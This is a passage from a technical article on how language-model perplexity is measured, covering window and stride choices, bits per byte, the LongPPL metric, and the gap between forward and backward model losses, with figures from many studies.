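| 3,072 | 18.40 | 18.3 |

When every prediction had a full window, increasing the window length stopped helping, and the longest windows did slightly worse. Press and colleagues concluded that the gain came largely from avoiding early tokens, and that the model might not be using any context beyond its training length. The standard model also moved ahead of the ALiBi model, scoring 18.03 against 18.3 at a window of 3,072 and a stride of 1. Neither this ranking nor the earlier one is very secure, because both gaps are only slightly larger than the standard deviation of 0.24 between runs of the standard model.

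ALiBi did have advantages. When the researchers gave 3,072-token windows to a standard model trained on 512-token inputs, its perplexity rose from 18.35 to 360, while the ALiBi model's barely changed. Training ALiBi models on longer inputs also helped. With a stride of 1 and each model tested at its own training length, perplexity fell from 17.98 for the 512-token model to 16.96 for the 3,072-token one, a difference that cuts in the test text cannot explain.

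### Current practice

Advice on which method to use differs. Hugging Face's documentation page *Perplexity of fixed-length models* recommends sliding windows because they come closer to the chain rule, with a stride of more than one token to save time. Biderman and colleagues made non-overlapping windows the default in their Language Model Evaluation Harness, a widely used testing program, because they take less computation and follow an established convention, which makes results easier to compare. They also point out that the early tokens in each window are a smaller share of the text when windows are long.

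That last reason holds for a single model with a long window. In the invented example, non-overlapping windows of 100,000 tokens would raise the mean loss by only 0.001 nats, but windows of 1,000 tokens would raise it by 0.1 nats. The default therefore still favours a long-window model when it is compared with a short-window one, as Biderman and colleagues acknowledge.

For small models with short windows, the evaluation method can affect the score as much as the model does. In spring 2026, OpenAI ran a contest to train the best language model in under ten minutes, with code and weights together limited to 16 megabytes. Entries were scored in bits per byte, the total loss in bits divided by the number of bytes in the text. *Parameter Golf* (Paudel and Sheshappanavar, 2026), an analysis of the submissions, reports that replacing non-overlapping windows of 1,024 tokens with a stride of 64 lowered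 the score by 0.032 without changing the model, but required 16 times as many passes. The best verified score improved from 1.2244 to 1.058 over the contest, so this change in measurement equalled about a fifth of the total improvement.

Another entry let the model keep learning during the test. It scored each chunk of text, trained on it before scoring the next, and reset the model at the end of each document. In OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us*, the organizers call such approaches valid under the rules but place them on the boundary between improving a model and changing how it is evaluated. Scores from such approaches are not comparable with those from a fixed model.

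Windows can also be too long. Maliyawala and Lisal (2026), in *Byte Patches versus BPE at Matched Data*, compared a model that predicts individual bytes with one that predicts tokens from a vocabulary of 8,000. Each had about 350 million parameters and trained on the same 10 billion bytes. The token model had trained on 512 tokens at a time, which is only about 900 bytes of computer code. Its score on code depended heavily on the window:

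| Context during the test on code | Token model, bits per byte | Byte model, bits per byte |
|---|---|---|
| Same span for both, at most 512 tokens | 0.600 | 0.656 |
| Fixed windows of 2,048 bytes | 0.843 | 0.669 |

A 2,048-byte window of code holds about 1,150 tokens on average, more than twice the token model's training length. The byte model was trained on 2,048-byte sequences, and its score barely changed. The token model's score therefore probably got worse mostly because the window exceeded its training length, rather than because of early tokens.

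The ranking on code changed even when both models stayed within their training lengths. When each used as much context as it had trained with, the byte model saw about twice as much code as the token model and won by 0.024 bits per byte. Maliyawala and Lisal treat the equal-span result as the main one, but they concede it is not neutral either, since it limits the byte model to the token model's shorter context. Equal spans test which model predicts better from the same text, while full windows test which complete system predicts better. The experiment covers one model size and one training run of each kind, so the rankings may not hold more widely.

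### Longer texts can look easier

A longer text can have a lower perplexity even when each text fits in one window, because its opening tokens, which the model predicts with little context, carry less weight in the mean loss.

Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes Pre-trained Language Models Better Zero-shot Learners?*, wanted to use perplexity to choose between prompts, but noticed that it tended to be lower for longer ones. A short Chinese sentence meaning "Auntie: Don't be too tired [haha]" had a perplexity of 17.21. When they put a string of nonsense in front of it, the perplexity fell to 5.85.

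The mean loss per token fell from 2.85 nats to 1.77, but the second figure covers the nonsense as well as the sentence, so the drop does not show that the sentence became easier to predict. The nonsense is nearly the same phrase twice, and repeated text is easy to predict. Counting each character and punctuation mark as one token, the text grew from 12 tokens to 37, and its total loss rose from about 34 nats to about 65.

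Lu and colleagues used a Chinese version of RoBERTa, which is not autoregressive. It predicts each token from the text on both sides, so each copy of the repeated phrase could help the model predict the other. Hugging Face warns that perplexity is not well defined for such models. The exact figures therefore do not carry over to ordinary language models, but the averaging problem does. To measure how a prefix affects a sentence, the evaluator should average the losses on the sentence's own tokens only, once with the prefix and once without. In their pilot study, Lu and colleagues dealt with the problem by comparing only sentences of 14 or 15 words, with prompts of similar length.

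### What to report with a perplexity

Readers can compare two perplexities only if they know how each was computed. Biderman and colleagues found that papers often leave out these details, and recommend publishing the evaluation code. A report should at least give the window length, the stride, and the model's training sequence length.

A paper that reports per-token loss should also state whether the evaluator added a start token and whether the score includes the first real token. These choices matter little for long documents. Maliyawala and Lisal's byte model could score the first byte of a document while their token model skipped the first token, and correcting the mismatch changed the gap between the models by at most 0.001 bits per byte. The choices matter more for short texts, because the first token of a 12-token sentence has a twelfth of the weight in the score.

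Document boundaries can matter more than the stride. Many web pages fit entirely in a current model's window, so changing the stride can't lower the high losses on their opening tokens. Evaluators should report whether they scored documents one at a time or joined them end to end.

The last essential is the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. One that produces longer tokens leaves fewer predictions to make, but each is harder. Bits per byte corrects for the number of tokens:

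$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{\text{tokens}}{\text{bytes}} \times \frac{\text{mean loss in nats}}{\ln 2}$$

Two of the tokenizers in OpenAI's contest averaged 2.4 and 3.7 bytes per token. At 1.1 bits per byte, a model using the first would have a per-token perplexity of 6.2 and a model using the second 16.8, even though they predict the text equally well. The byte count must cover exactly the text the model scored. Recent comparisons across tokenizers commonly use bits per byte. For example, *Byte Language Models* (2026) applies it to 18,523 validation documents.

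Bits per byte still depends on the tokenizer. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, considered untrained models that give every token in the vocabulary the same probability. A larger vocabulary raises the loss per token but reduces the number of tokens, and the two effects do not cancel. On English web text, a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens gave the lowest bits per byte. Bits per byte fairly measures how well a model and its tokenizer together predict a text, but it cannot show how much of the difference between two such pairs comes from what the models learned. A report should therefore name the tokenizer even when it gives bits per byte.

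A complete statement can still be short, as in this example: "Perplexity is 12.4 (0.86 bits per byte), measured with a window of 4,096 tokens, equal to the training length, and a stride of 1,024. We put a start token before each document and scored each document separately, including its first token. Our tokenizer has 50,000 entries and averages 4.2 bytes per token on this text. The code and vocabulary are public."

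## Finding the tokens that depend on distant context

Perplexity is a poor measure of whether a model uses distant text, even when reported with its window, stride and tokenizer. It averages the loss over every token, and most tokens can be predicted from nearby words. In "The Department of Energy awarded the contract to", the word "of" can be predicted from "Department" alone, while predicting the contractor's name that comes next may require a paragraph 10,000 tokens earlier.

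Suppose one token in 70 depends on distant text, and a new training method lowers the loss on those tokens by 1 nat. The mean loss falls by 0.014 nats, which lowers a perplexity of 10.00 to 9.86. If the method also raised the loss on all the other tokens by 0.015 nats, the overall perplexity would end up slightly above 10.00.

Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-Context Language Modeling?*, observed this kind of dilution in LongEval, a retrieval test. The prompt lists many lines, each with a name and a random number, and then asks for the number in one of them. The standard answer repeats the wording of the question before giving the number. Fang and colleagues measured perplexity separately on the number and on the rest of the answer. For CLEX-7B, a model built for long contexts, they found:

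| Prompt length (tokens) | Accuracy | Perplexity on the number | Perplexity on the rest of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 82% | 1.31 | 2.22 |
| 11,000 | 58% | 1.51 | 2.17 |
| 28,000 | 24% | 2.59 | 2.24 |

Accuracy fell sharply as the prompts got longer, and perplexity on the number roughly doubled. Perplexity on the surrounding words barely changed, because the model could copy them from the question just above.

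Earlier papers had reported this mismatch. *Giraffe* (2023) reports that, within the lengths its models could handle, perplexity was less sensitive than a retrieval task to declines in how well the models used context, and that the two measures ranked the models differently. *Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?* (2024) argues that perplexity may reflect only how well a model handles local information.

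### The LongPPL method

Ordinary documents have no marked answers, so Fang and colleagues needed another way to find the tokens that matter. Their metric, LongPPL, relies on a second, strong model (the reference model) to pick them out:

1. Run the reference model over a long document and record its loss on each token with the full context, $\ell^{\text{full}}_{\text{ref}}$.
2. Score each token again with only the most recent 4,096 or so tokens visible, giving $\ell^{\text{short}}_{\text{ref}}$.
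3. Keep a token only if the full context lowers its loss by more than 2 nats and brings it below 2 nats.
4. Run the model under test over the document with the full context, average its loss over the kept tokens, and take the exponential.

In symbols, with $\mathcal{K}$ for the set of kept tokens:

$$\mathcal{K} = \{t : \ell^{\text{short}}_{\text{ref}}(x_t) - \ell^{\text{full}}_{\text{ref}}(x_t) > 2,\ \ \ell^{\text{full}}_{\text{ref}}(x_t) < 2\}$$

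$$\text{LongPPL} = \exp\Big(\frac{1}{|\mathcal{K}|}\sum_{t\in\mathcal{K}} \ell^{\text{full}}_{\text{model}}(x_t)\Big)$$

The difference in the first condition is the reference model's estimate of the PMI between the token and the distant text, given the recent text. A fall of at least 2 nats means the distant text made the token at least 7.4 times as probable. A loss below 2 nats means the token's final probability was above 13.5%.

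Here are three invented examples of tokens from a government report, with losses in nats. "Halvorsen" is a contractor whose name last appeared 9,000 tokens earlier, and "417" is a page count that can't be inferred from the rest of the report.

| Token | Reference, short context | Reference, full context | Fall | Kept? | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| of | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.01 | No | 0.10 | 0.20 |
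| Halvorsen | 5.20 | 0.60 | 4.60 | Yes | 2.40 | 0.90 |
| 417 | 8.50 | 5.90 | 2.60 | No | 5.90 | 7.60 |

Over all three tokens, model A has a mean loss of 2.80 and a perplexity of 16.4, while model B has a mean loss of 2.90 and a perplexity of 18.2. LongPPL counts only "Halvorsen", which gives 11.0 for model A and 2.5 for model B. Model B predicts the name much better, but it predicts the page count so much worse that its average loss over all three tokens is higher.

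The page count passes the first condition because the distant text at least suggested a number of about that size, but the second condition removes it. Without the second condition, hard tokens like this one dominate the average, and Fang and colleagues found that LongPPL then had almost no correlation with two of their three benchmarks.

On LongEval, where the right tokens are known in advance, the first condition alone separated the number from the rest of the answer with 85.6% accuracy. Using both losses raised this to 98.2%.

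To save time, Fang and colleagues moved the start of the short context forward 1,024 tokens at a time, so its length varied between 4,096 and 5,119 tokens. A token that depends on something 3,000 tokens back therefore never counts as depending on distant context. When the reference model and the model under test split text into tokens differently, the evaluator has to match the kept tokens by the characters they cover.

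Selecting the tokens adds considerable computation. Scoring a document with Mistral-7B took 2.8 seconds for ordinary perplexity, 11.3 seconds for LongPPL with an 8-billion-parameter reference model, and 56.4 seconds with a 72-billion-parameter one. But the selection can be saved and reused for every model tested on the same documents.

*Beyond Length* applies the same comparison of long and short contexts to whole training samples to choose data for long-context training.

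### Agreement with benchmarks

Fang and colleagues calculated both metrics for nine models on 50 government reports of up to 32,000 tokens, with Qwen2-72B-Instruct as the reference model. Seven of the nine had 6 or 7 billion parameters, and the other two were Qwen1.5-14B and Mixtral-8x7B. The team then compared the results with the models' scores on three long-context benchmarks. Lower perplexity should go with higher scores, so a useful metric has a correlation close to −1 with those scores.

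| Benchmark | Tasks | Ordinary perplexity | LongPPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongBench | Question answering, summarization, code completion and others | −0.18 | −0.96 |
| LongEval | Finding a number in a list of 1,350 lines | 0.24 | −0.86 |
| RULER | Synthetic retrieval, tracking and question answering | 0.27 | −0.84 |

(Elsewhere the paper gives −0.11, 0.31 and 0.33 for ordinary perplexity, which does not change the conclusion.) CLEX-7B had the second-best ordinary perplexity of the nine models but the worst LongPPL.

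LongPPL seems to measure more than how well a model copies phrases that occurred earlier. When the researchers calculated perplexity only on repeated phrases of three or more words, the correlations were much weaker, at −0.41, −0.10 and −0.05.

Nine models are a small sample. By the standard approximation, a correlation of −0.84 across nine points has a 95% interval from about −0.97 to −0.40, and a correlation of 0.27 has one from −0.48 to 0.79. LongPPL clearly did better here, but the data do not rule out a moderate link between ordinary perplexity and the benchmarks. The models also used different tokenizers, so their ordinary perplexities were not strictly comparable, which may explain some of the missing correlation.

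### Long-context and short-context tokens during training

In *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early*, Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) applied the method on a much larger scale, to 10,000 government reports containing about 328 million tokens. With Llama-3.1-8B as the reference model, 1.42% of the tokens met both conditions for LongPPL.

They also defined a complementary metric, ShortPPL, which covers tokens on which the reference model's loss is below 2 nats with the full context and even lower with only the nearest 4,096 tokens. These tokens made up 25.20% of the total.

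The remaining 73.4% of tokens belong to neither group, either because their loss stays at 2 nats or more even with the full context or because the distant text lowers it by no more than 2 nats. The two percentages depend heavily on the thresholds. A token whose loss falls from 1.9 to 0.1 nats just misses the long-context group, while a difference of a thousandth of a nat is enough to put a token in the short-context group.

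Qiao and colleagues used the two metrics to track long-context continual pretraining, in which a model already trained on short sequences trains further on long ones. Their largest model, with 1.22 billion parameters, trained on about 370 billion tokens in 4,096-token sequences, then on about 100 billion more in 32,768-token sequences.

Loss on both long-context and short-context tokens fell during the second stage, but long-context loss fell faster. About 4 billion tokens into this stage, a given percentage increase in long-context training data reduced long-context loss by 3.35 times as many nats as short-context loss. By the end of the stage, this ratio had fallen to 2.22.

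This comparison is more informative than the fall in LongPPL alone. LongPPL can fall because the model gets better at predicting text in general, or government reports in particular. Such gains should lower ShortPPL too, so the faster fall in LongPPL suggests that the model was also learning to use distant text. Qiao and colleagues caution that the ratio does not show exactly how much of the improvement came from each cause.

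Scores on RULER support this reading, though only for some tasks. Over the same period, the model's score rose from 18.75 to 45.00 on a task that asks for several hidden items at once, and from 10.20 to 28.75 on one where a single key has several values. Its scores on the hardest retrieval task and on variable tracking stayed close to zero, so a falling LongPPL does not mean every long-context skill is improving.

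Some of the same researchers had tested LongPPL more directly a few months earlier. In *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures*, Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied hybrid models, which alternate full-attention layers with layers that reduce computation by attending only to nearby text or compressing what came before. When they limited the full-attention layers to roughly the last 2,048 tokens, LongPPL rose sharply in every hybrid, as it should when a model loses access to distant text. Limiting the other layers in the same way made little difference.

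The hybrids also had nearly identical losses on ordinary web text, even early in training, when their LongPPL differed widely. But the web text was used to test short-context prediction, so the result does not show whether their ordinary perplexity on long documents would also have been similar.

### The case for ordinary perplexity

Researchers disagree about whether ordinary perplexity fails on long texts. *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025) lists three groups that found no correlation between different models' long-context perplexity and their comprehension of long texts. It also cites a controlled comparison by Yi Lu and colleagues that supports the opposite view, and concludes that perplexity is an effective indicator.

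These findings may be compatible, because ordinary perplexity depends on much besides the use of distant text. Fang and colleagues tested nine models, with Llama-3.1-8B as the reference model. On the selected tokens, the best and worst models differed by 0.58 nats. If those tokens make up 1.42% of the text, as in the larger set of government reports, they account for a difference of only 0.008 nats in mean loss. The models' ordinary mean losses differed by up to 0.39 nats, nearly 50 times as much. Differences in size, training data and tokenizer can easily explain a gap of that size.

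In a controlled comparison, the models share most of these features, so the remaining differences in perplexity depend more on how each one handles long inputs. A poor method of extending the context window often worsens predictions of every kind, and ordinary perplexity detects this well. In the *Giraffe* experiments, for instance, perplexity rose sharply once the context was too long for the model to handle. Ordinary perplexity is therefore a reasonable way to compare variants of one model, but not models from different developers.

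### Limits of the selection

LongPPL depends on the reference model. When Fang and colleagues used each model to select its own tokens, eight of the nine models scored between 1.64 and 1.75, because each was evaluated on tokens it already predicted well. Using one strong reference model for all nine avoids this, but the choice of reference still affects the ranking. With Qwen2-72B-Instruct as the reference, Qwen2-7B ranked sixth and the correlation between LongPPL and LongBench was −0.96. With Mistral Large 2, Qwen2-7B ranked second and the correlation was −0.79.

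A reference model can also select only tokens for which it can use the distant text. If a clue is too subtle for Llama-3.1-8B, the token that depends on it is left out of the average, so predicting that token doesn't improve a stronger model's score.

The thresholds have a smaller effect. Lowering the required fall from 2 nats to 1 weakened the correlation with RULER from −0.84 to −0.69. Tightening the other condition to require a final loss below 1 nat strengthened it to −0.92.

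A less obvious problem is that the selection depends on which token occurred. Suppose that at many points in a report, a contractor's name and the word "the" are equally likely to come next, and that the name is unlikely without the distant text. A perfect predictor gives each a probability of 50%. LongPPL includes only the cases where the name occurred, so the perfect predictor's LongPPL is 2.0. An overconfident model that always gives the name 95% has a LongPPL of 1.05, which wrongly looks better. Over all the cases, its mean loss is 1.52 nats, against 0.69 for the perfect predictor. ShortPPL would reveal the overconfidence because it includes the cases where "the" came next, so it makes sense to report both metrics.

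Scores for single documents can be unreliable because some documents contain very few selected tokens. In the 10,000 government reports, the number per report ranged from 6 to 7,127, with a median of 330. If the losses on selected tokens have a standard deviation of 1.5 nats, the standard error of the mean is about 0.08 nats with 330 tokens and 0.61 nats with 6. An error of 0.61 nats changes the perplexity by a factor of 1.8. The true error is probably larger, since several of the tokens may be repeats of one name.

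Qiao and colleagues dealt with this by averaging over all selected tokens in the collection at once. The drawback is that the report with 7,127 selected tokens counts as much as nearly 1,200 reports with 6 each.

LongPPL is also of little use on short texts. In *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Prasad, Joshi and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Gemma-3 4B, on mathematical word problems with solutions in 14 styles, and looked for a measure that would predict which style led to the highest accuracy. Lower ordinary perplexity of the solutions, measured before this training, went with higher accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.82. Versions of LongPPL with short contexts of 64 and 256 tokens reached only 0.60 and 0.62.

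Average solution length ranged from 9 to 879 tokens depending on the style, so there was little distant text to use. Prasad and colleagues also had a different aim, which was to find out which texts a model learns most from rather than which model best uses a long context.

### Position interpolation and arithmetic

A model can have a lower overall perplexity on long inputs and still do worse than chance on the tokens that matter. Wu, Liu and Jadbabaie (2026), in *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage*, found this when they tested Llama-2-7B on strings of random arithmetic problems, such as 47 × 312 = 14664. The strings ran to 16,384 tokens, beyond the model's context window of 4,096.

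Llama-2 represents the distance between two tokens by a set of rotation angles, a method called rotary position embedding (RoPE). Without adjustment, the model failed on problems beyond its training window. Position interpolation, a common remedy, shrinks the angles so that a longer text fits into the range used in training. Stretching the window from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens means dividing the angles by four, so tokens 8 places apart get the angles originally used for tokens 2 places apart.

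Interpolation could lower the overall perplexity on the long strings, although it stayed well above the original model's perplexity within its training window. At about 16,000 tokens, perplexity on the answer tokens was roughly 16 (a loss of 2.77 nats per token), which is worse than the 10 (2.30 nats) that guessing evenly among the ten digits would have given.

A model can do worse than guessing if it is confident in wrong answers. If it assigns 90% probability to a wrong digit and splits the rest evenly among the other nine, its loss on the right digit is 4.5 nats.

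The overall figure hides this because many of the tokens in each problem are not part of the answer. The operands are random, so no model can predict them well, while the equals sign is easy to predict. A model can lower its loss on these tokens by learning the format and the digit frequencies, without doing any arithmetic.

Wu and colleagues attribute the failure to the way interpolation blurs the positions of nearby tokens when it extends the model's range. Interpolation works when the connections in a long text are roughly stretched versions of those in a short one, which they found to be approximately true of natural language. But a longer string of arithmetic problems only contains more problems, and each answer still depends on the exact positions of a few digits just before it. With interpolation, the model's accuracy dropped even at lengths it had previously handled well.

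LongPPL would probably miss this failure too. Each answer depends on the tokens just before it, so a capable reference model would predict it about equally well with or without the distant text, and LongPPL would exclude the answer digits from its average. To detect the problem, an evaluator has to score those digits separately, as Fang and colleagues did with the numbers in LongEval.

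## Comparing models that read forward and backward

The lowest possible total loss is the same in either direction, so if a forward and a backward model have different mean losses on the same text, the difference reflects how well each one learned it.

### The size of the gap

The controlled comparison trains two models from scratch with the same architecture, tokenizer, data and settings. One receives each stretch of text in its original order and learns to predict the next token, while the other receives the same tokens in reverse and learns to predict the previous one. Both sequences begin with a start token.

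Papadopoulos and colleagues compared forward and backward models on CC-100, a collection of filtered web text in many languages. Their main models were transformers with 405 million parameters and a 256-token context, trained on about 27 billion tokens. In English, the final loss on held-out text was 2.880 nats per token forward and 0.76% higher backward, a gap of 0.022 nats. In French, it was 2.788 nats per token forward and 2.65% higher backward, a gap of 0.074 nats per token, or about 19 nats over a 256-token window.

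The gap was larger in larger models:

| Parameters | French, forward loss | French, backward | English, forward loss | English, backward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.9 million | 4.525 | +0.15% | 4.599 | −0.33% |
| 13.7 million | 3.964 | +0.63% | 4.064 | +0.10% |
| 22.0 million | 3.683 | +1.49% | 3.799 | +0.11% |
| 55.6 million | 3.293 | +1.64% | 3.416 | +0.26% |
| 162 million | 2.979 | +2.07% | 3.081 | +0.49% |
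| 405 million | 2.788 | +2.65% | 2.880 | +0.76% |

Most of these figures come from single training runs. Repeated runs of the 405-million-parameter model on Greek gave losses of 2.802 ± 0.005 forward and 2.871 ± 0.003 backward. Chance variation of that size is far too small to explain the Greek gap of 2.46%, but it is as large as the English gap in the 14- and 22-million-parameter models.

The gap also grew with context length, which the researchers varied from 16 to 512 tokens in both languages. They had expected almost no gap in very short contexts, because a model given just pairs of tokens can learn only how often each pair occurs, which is equally easy in either direction.

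Backward losses were also higher in nine other languages, by between 0.94% (Turkish) and 2.4% (Greek) at 405 million parameters. These included Arabic and Hebrew, whose right-to-left scripts don't affect the comparison because the text is stored in the order people speak it. Older recurrent networks had a smaller gap, at most 0.66% in French and 0.34% in English.

The researchers had trained the tokenizer on forward text, which could have biased the comparison. So they reversed the Greek and French text letter by letter, trained a new tokenizer on the result, and trained both models again. The model that read in the natural direction still did better, by about the same margin.

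Papadopoulos and colleagues used two tokenizers, one trained on normal text and one on reversed text, and trained a forward and a backward model with each. Both models in each pair therefore predicted the same tokens. Luo and colleagues object that a tokenizer trained on reversed text divides it into different tokens, which makes losses incomparable. This would affect a comparison between a forward model on one tokenizer and a backward model on the other, but not one between models that share a tokenizer.

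### Replications and exceptions

The gap also appears in larger models. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Reversal Blessing*, trained pairs of models on 350 billion tokens of English web text, using each document only once:

| Model and data | Forward loss | Backward loss | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters, DCLM | 2.668 | 2.724 | +2.10% |
| 2 billion parameters, FineWeb-Edu | 2.345 | 2.396 | +2.17% |
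| 8 billion parameters, FineWeb-Edu | 2.087 | 2.138 | +2.44% |

On FineWeb-Edu, the gap was 0.051 nats at both sizes. The percentage rose only because the larger model's loss was lower, so this comparison does not support the idea that the gap keeps growing with size. (The backward models nevertheless did better on some multiple-choice tests.)

Luo and colleagues ran the strictest comparison, training 27 GPT-2 models on neuroscience papers. They used three model sizes, three random starting points and three token orders: forward, backward and one fixed scramble. All the models shared a tokenizer and began with a start token. Forward and backward perplexities for individual texts correlated above 0.99, but forward perplexity was consistently lower. The average gap, divided by its standard deviation across texts, was 0.19 at 124 million parameters, 0.42 at 355 million and 0.67 at 774 million.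 The scrambled order was more than 2 standard deviations worse than either direction at every size.

The main dissent is *Reverse Modeling in Large Language Models* (2024). Yu, Xu and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch on web text in English, German, Korean and Arabic, and reported that the forward and backward loss curves were almost identical. A 2% gap would be hard to see on such curves, since it is only about 0.05 nats and training lowers the loss by several nats.

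The paper's comparison of individual texts is harder to reconcile with the other results. The differences between forward and backward loss centred on zero, and more than half the texts had a lower loss backward. This tendency was stronger in books and scientific papers than in web pages. A large forward advantage in a minority of texts could still make the average loss higher backward, but the paper does not report such an advantage.

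Yu and colleagues also plotted the two losses by position. Forward loss stayed roughly level through a text, while backward loss started above it, fell steadily and ended below it. A comparison at a single position could therefore favour either direction, regardless of which model had learned better.

Several studies have reversed each sentence separately and kept the sentences in their usual order, which is a different test from reversing a whole text. Yang, Aoyama and colleagues (2025), in *Anything Goes?*, trained small GPT-2 models on 12 languages and found the natural order easier than full reversal in every one. However, *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) reports that Italian was harder than its reversed version. The disagreement over Italian is unresolved.

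Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Scaling Makes It Possible* that sentence reversal raised perplexity by 1.1% for GPT-2 but lowered it by 0.5% for two Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. The Llama models had already learned English from ordinary text before the researchers fine-tuned them, so the result shows how well a pretrained model adapts to reversed sentences. It doesn't show which order is easier to learn from scratch.

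### Multiplying and factoring primes

To see how a gap could arise, Papadopoulos and colleagues built a dataset in which they could calculate the minimum loss exactly. Each string contains two primes, $p < q$, followed by their product with its digits reversed. With primes padded to four digits, 19 × 23 = 437 becomes 0019 × 0023 ↔ 73400000. The experiment used primes below 100,000, padded to five digits, and 100 million randomly drawn strings.

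There are about 46 million such pairs, all equally likely, so the minimum total loss is ln(46 million), or 17.64 nats. For a model that reads forward, all of this loss falls on the primes, because they determine the product. For a model that reads backward, it all falls on the product, which determines the primes because a number has only one prime factorization.

The researchers trained a 405-million-parameter model in each direction. These are its losses in nats, with small discrepancies from rounding:

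| Part | Forward minimum | Forward loss | Excess | Backward minimum | Backward loss | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $p$ | 8.98 | 8.98 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| $q$ | 8.67 | 8.67 | 0 | 0 | 8.41 | 8.41 |
| Product | 0 | 4.55 | 4.55 | 17.64 | 21.56 | 3.92 |
| Total | 17.64 | 22.20 | 4.55 | 17.64 | 29.99 | 12.35 |

(The paper's text gives the backward total as 30.2, but the three parts add up to 29.99.)

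The forward model's loss of 17.65 nats on the two primes is as low as possible, because the primes are random. Its only avoidable loss is the 4.55 nats on the product, which come entirely from imperfect multiplication, since both factors are already in the context.

The backward model predicts the product first, with an excess loss of 3.92 nats there. It has not fully learned which numbers in this range are products of two primes. Its total loss on the product is 21.56 nats. By a rough calculation, a predictor would do almost as well, at about 21.6 nats, if it used only how large such products tend to be and the fact that nearly all of them end in 1, 3, 7 or 9.

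The largest failure comes next, on $q$. The product is now in the context and determines $q$ completely, yet the loss is 8.41 nats, only 0.57 less than it would be without the product (8.98). The model could achieve even this reduction without factoring. A large product makes a large $q$ more likely, and if the primes were spread evenly, knowing the product's approximate size would reduce the loss by about 0.58 nats. Once the model also has $q$, it can find $p$ by division, and its loss on $p$ is only 0.02 nats.

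The backward model has all the information it needs to determine $q$, and a conventional program could factor a ten-digit number immediately. But a transformer performs a fixed amount of computation for each token, and the backward model had not learned to factor within that limit. Papadopoulos and colleagues expect further training to remove the forward model's multiplication errors long before the backward model learns to factor.

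Both models in this experiment read the same strings, one from each end, so their minimum total losses must be equal. Luo and colleagues nevertheless dismiss the experiment because they think it reverses the logic of a problem and not its tokens.

As a control, Zhang and colleagues wrote multiplication problems in both orders. When the factors came first, the forward model's mean training loss was 0.86 nats per token and the backward model's was 0.94. When the product came first, the two figures were reversed. The model that had to multiply had the lower loss, whether it read forward or backward.

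### The sparsity explanation

Ordinary text contains little arithmetic, so Papadopoulos and colleagues looked for a more general reason why one direction might be easier to predict. Their explanation relies on sparsity, meaning that each predicted item depends on only a few others. A rule can be sparse in one direction and much less sparse in the other.

They studied strings made of two lists of bits, $x$ and $y$, in which each bit of $y$ is the sum of certain bits of $x$, keeping only whether the sum is even or odd. Here is a four-bit example:

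$$y_1 = x_1,\quad y_2 = x_1 + x_2,\quad y_3 = x_2 + x_3,\quad y_4 = x_3 + x_4$$

A model reading forward needs at most two bits of $x$ to predict each bit of $y$. The first bit of $x$ that a backward model predicts is $x_4 = y_1 + y_2 + y_3 + y_4$, which depends on all four bits of $y$. The sequence contains the same information in either order, but the backward rule is harder to learn from examples.

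The researchers tested three parts of this argument:

- They generated random sparse rules on 30 bits and calculated their inverses, which on average were less sparse.
- They trained transformers on 25-bit rules and found that sparser rules were generally easier to learn.
- They trained a forward and a backward model on a sparse 20-bit rule until both had nearly mastered it, then made small changes to the rule. After 400 more training steps, the forward model had adapted better. With six changes, its loss was 0.367 against 0.387 for the backward model. With two changes, the difference was within the margin of error.

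Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest that people can teach each other a new way of speaking only if it is a simple change to what the listener already expects. Listeners hear words in order, so the changes that survive are simple in the forward direction. Their inverses will usually be more complicated and harder for a backward reader to learn. Over time, this would give every human language a forward advantage.

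The account correctly implies that the direction in which a language is written should not matter, and it fits the forward advantage in all eleven languages. But Papadopoulos and colleagues devised it to explain these results, so the results are not an independent test of it. The experiments with bits confirm that transformers learn sparse rules more easily, but the researchers chose rules that were sparse in the forward direction. The claim that dependencies in real sentences are sparser forward than backward is still a conjecture, as is the evolutionary story. The account also does not explain why the gap is more than three times as large in French as in English.

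A direct test would estimate how many words of context are needed to predict each word in each direction, and check whether languages with a larger difference also have a larger loss gap. Another test would pass artificial languages between learners that read backward. If the account is right, those languages should become easier to predict backward than forward.

In *LEDOM*, Yin, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained forward and backward models with 2 and 7 billion parameters on 435 billion tokens. The backward models again learned more slowly and ended with a higher loss. *LEDOM* attributes this to left context being more informative than right context on average. That cannot be true over whole texts, because the conditional entropies of the tokens add up to the same total in both directions.

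The other explanation is attention bias, which is what Luo and colleagues traced their gaps to. Reversing a text doesn't change the distance between any two tokens, so a bias toward nearby tokens cannot by itself favour one direction. A bias toward the tokens read first might, because those are the start of the text for the forward model and the end for the backward model.

### Is the training objective blind to direction?

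Sahasrabudhe (2025), in *Reversal Invariance*, gives a theoretical argument that seems to rule out any gap. The theorem states that for every setting $\theta$ of a model's parameters, there is a matching setting $\Psi(\theta)$ with the same loss on the reversed data:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta;\,D) = \mathcal{L}(\Psi(\theta);\,\text{reversed } D)$$

Sahasrabudhe concludes that matched forward and backward training runs should have indistinguishable learning curves. This assumes that a tokenizer trained on reversed text would split it in the same places as the original, and that the model's position signals can also be reversed.

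The conclusion does not follow, because the proof reverses both the text and the causal mask, which hides the tokens a transformer has yet to predict. With both reversed, "The capital of Mongolia is Ulaanbaatar" runs from right to left, but the model still predicts forward, using the other five words to predict "Ulaanbaatar". The controlled comparison reverses only the text, so the model starts with "Ulaanbaatar" and has to predict "is". The theorem does not show that this is as easy to learn as forward prediction.

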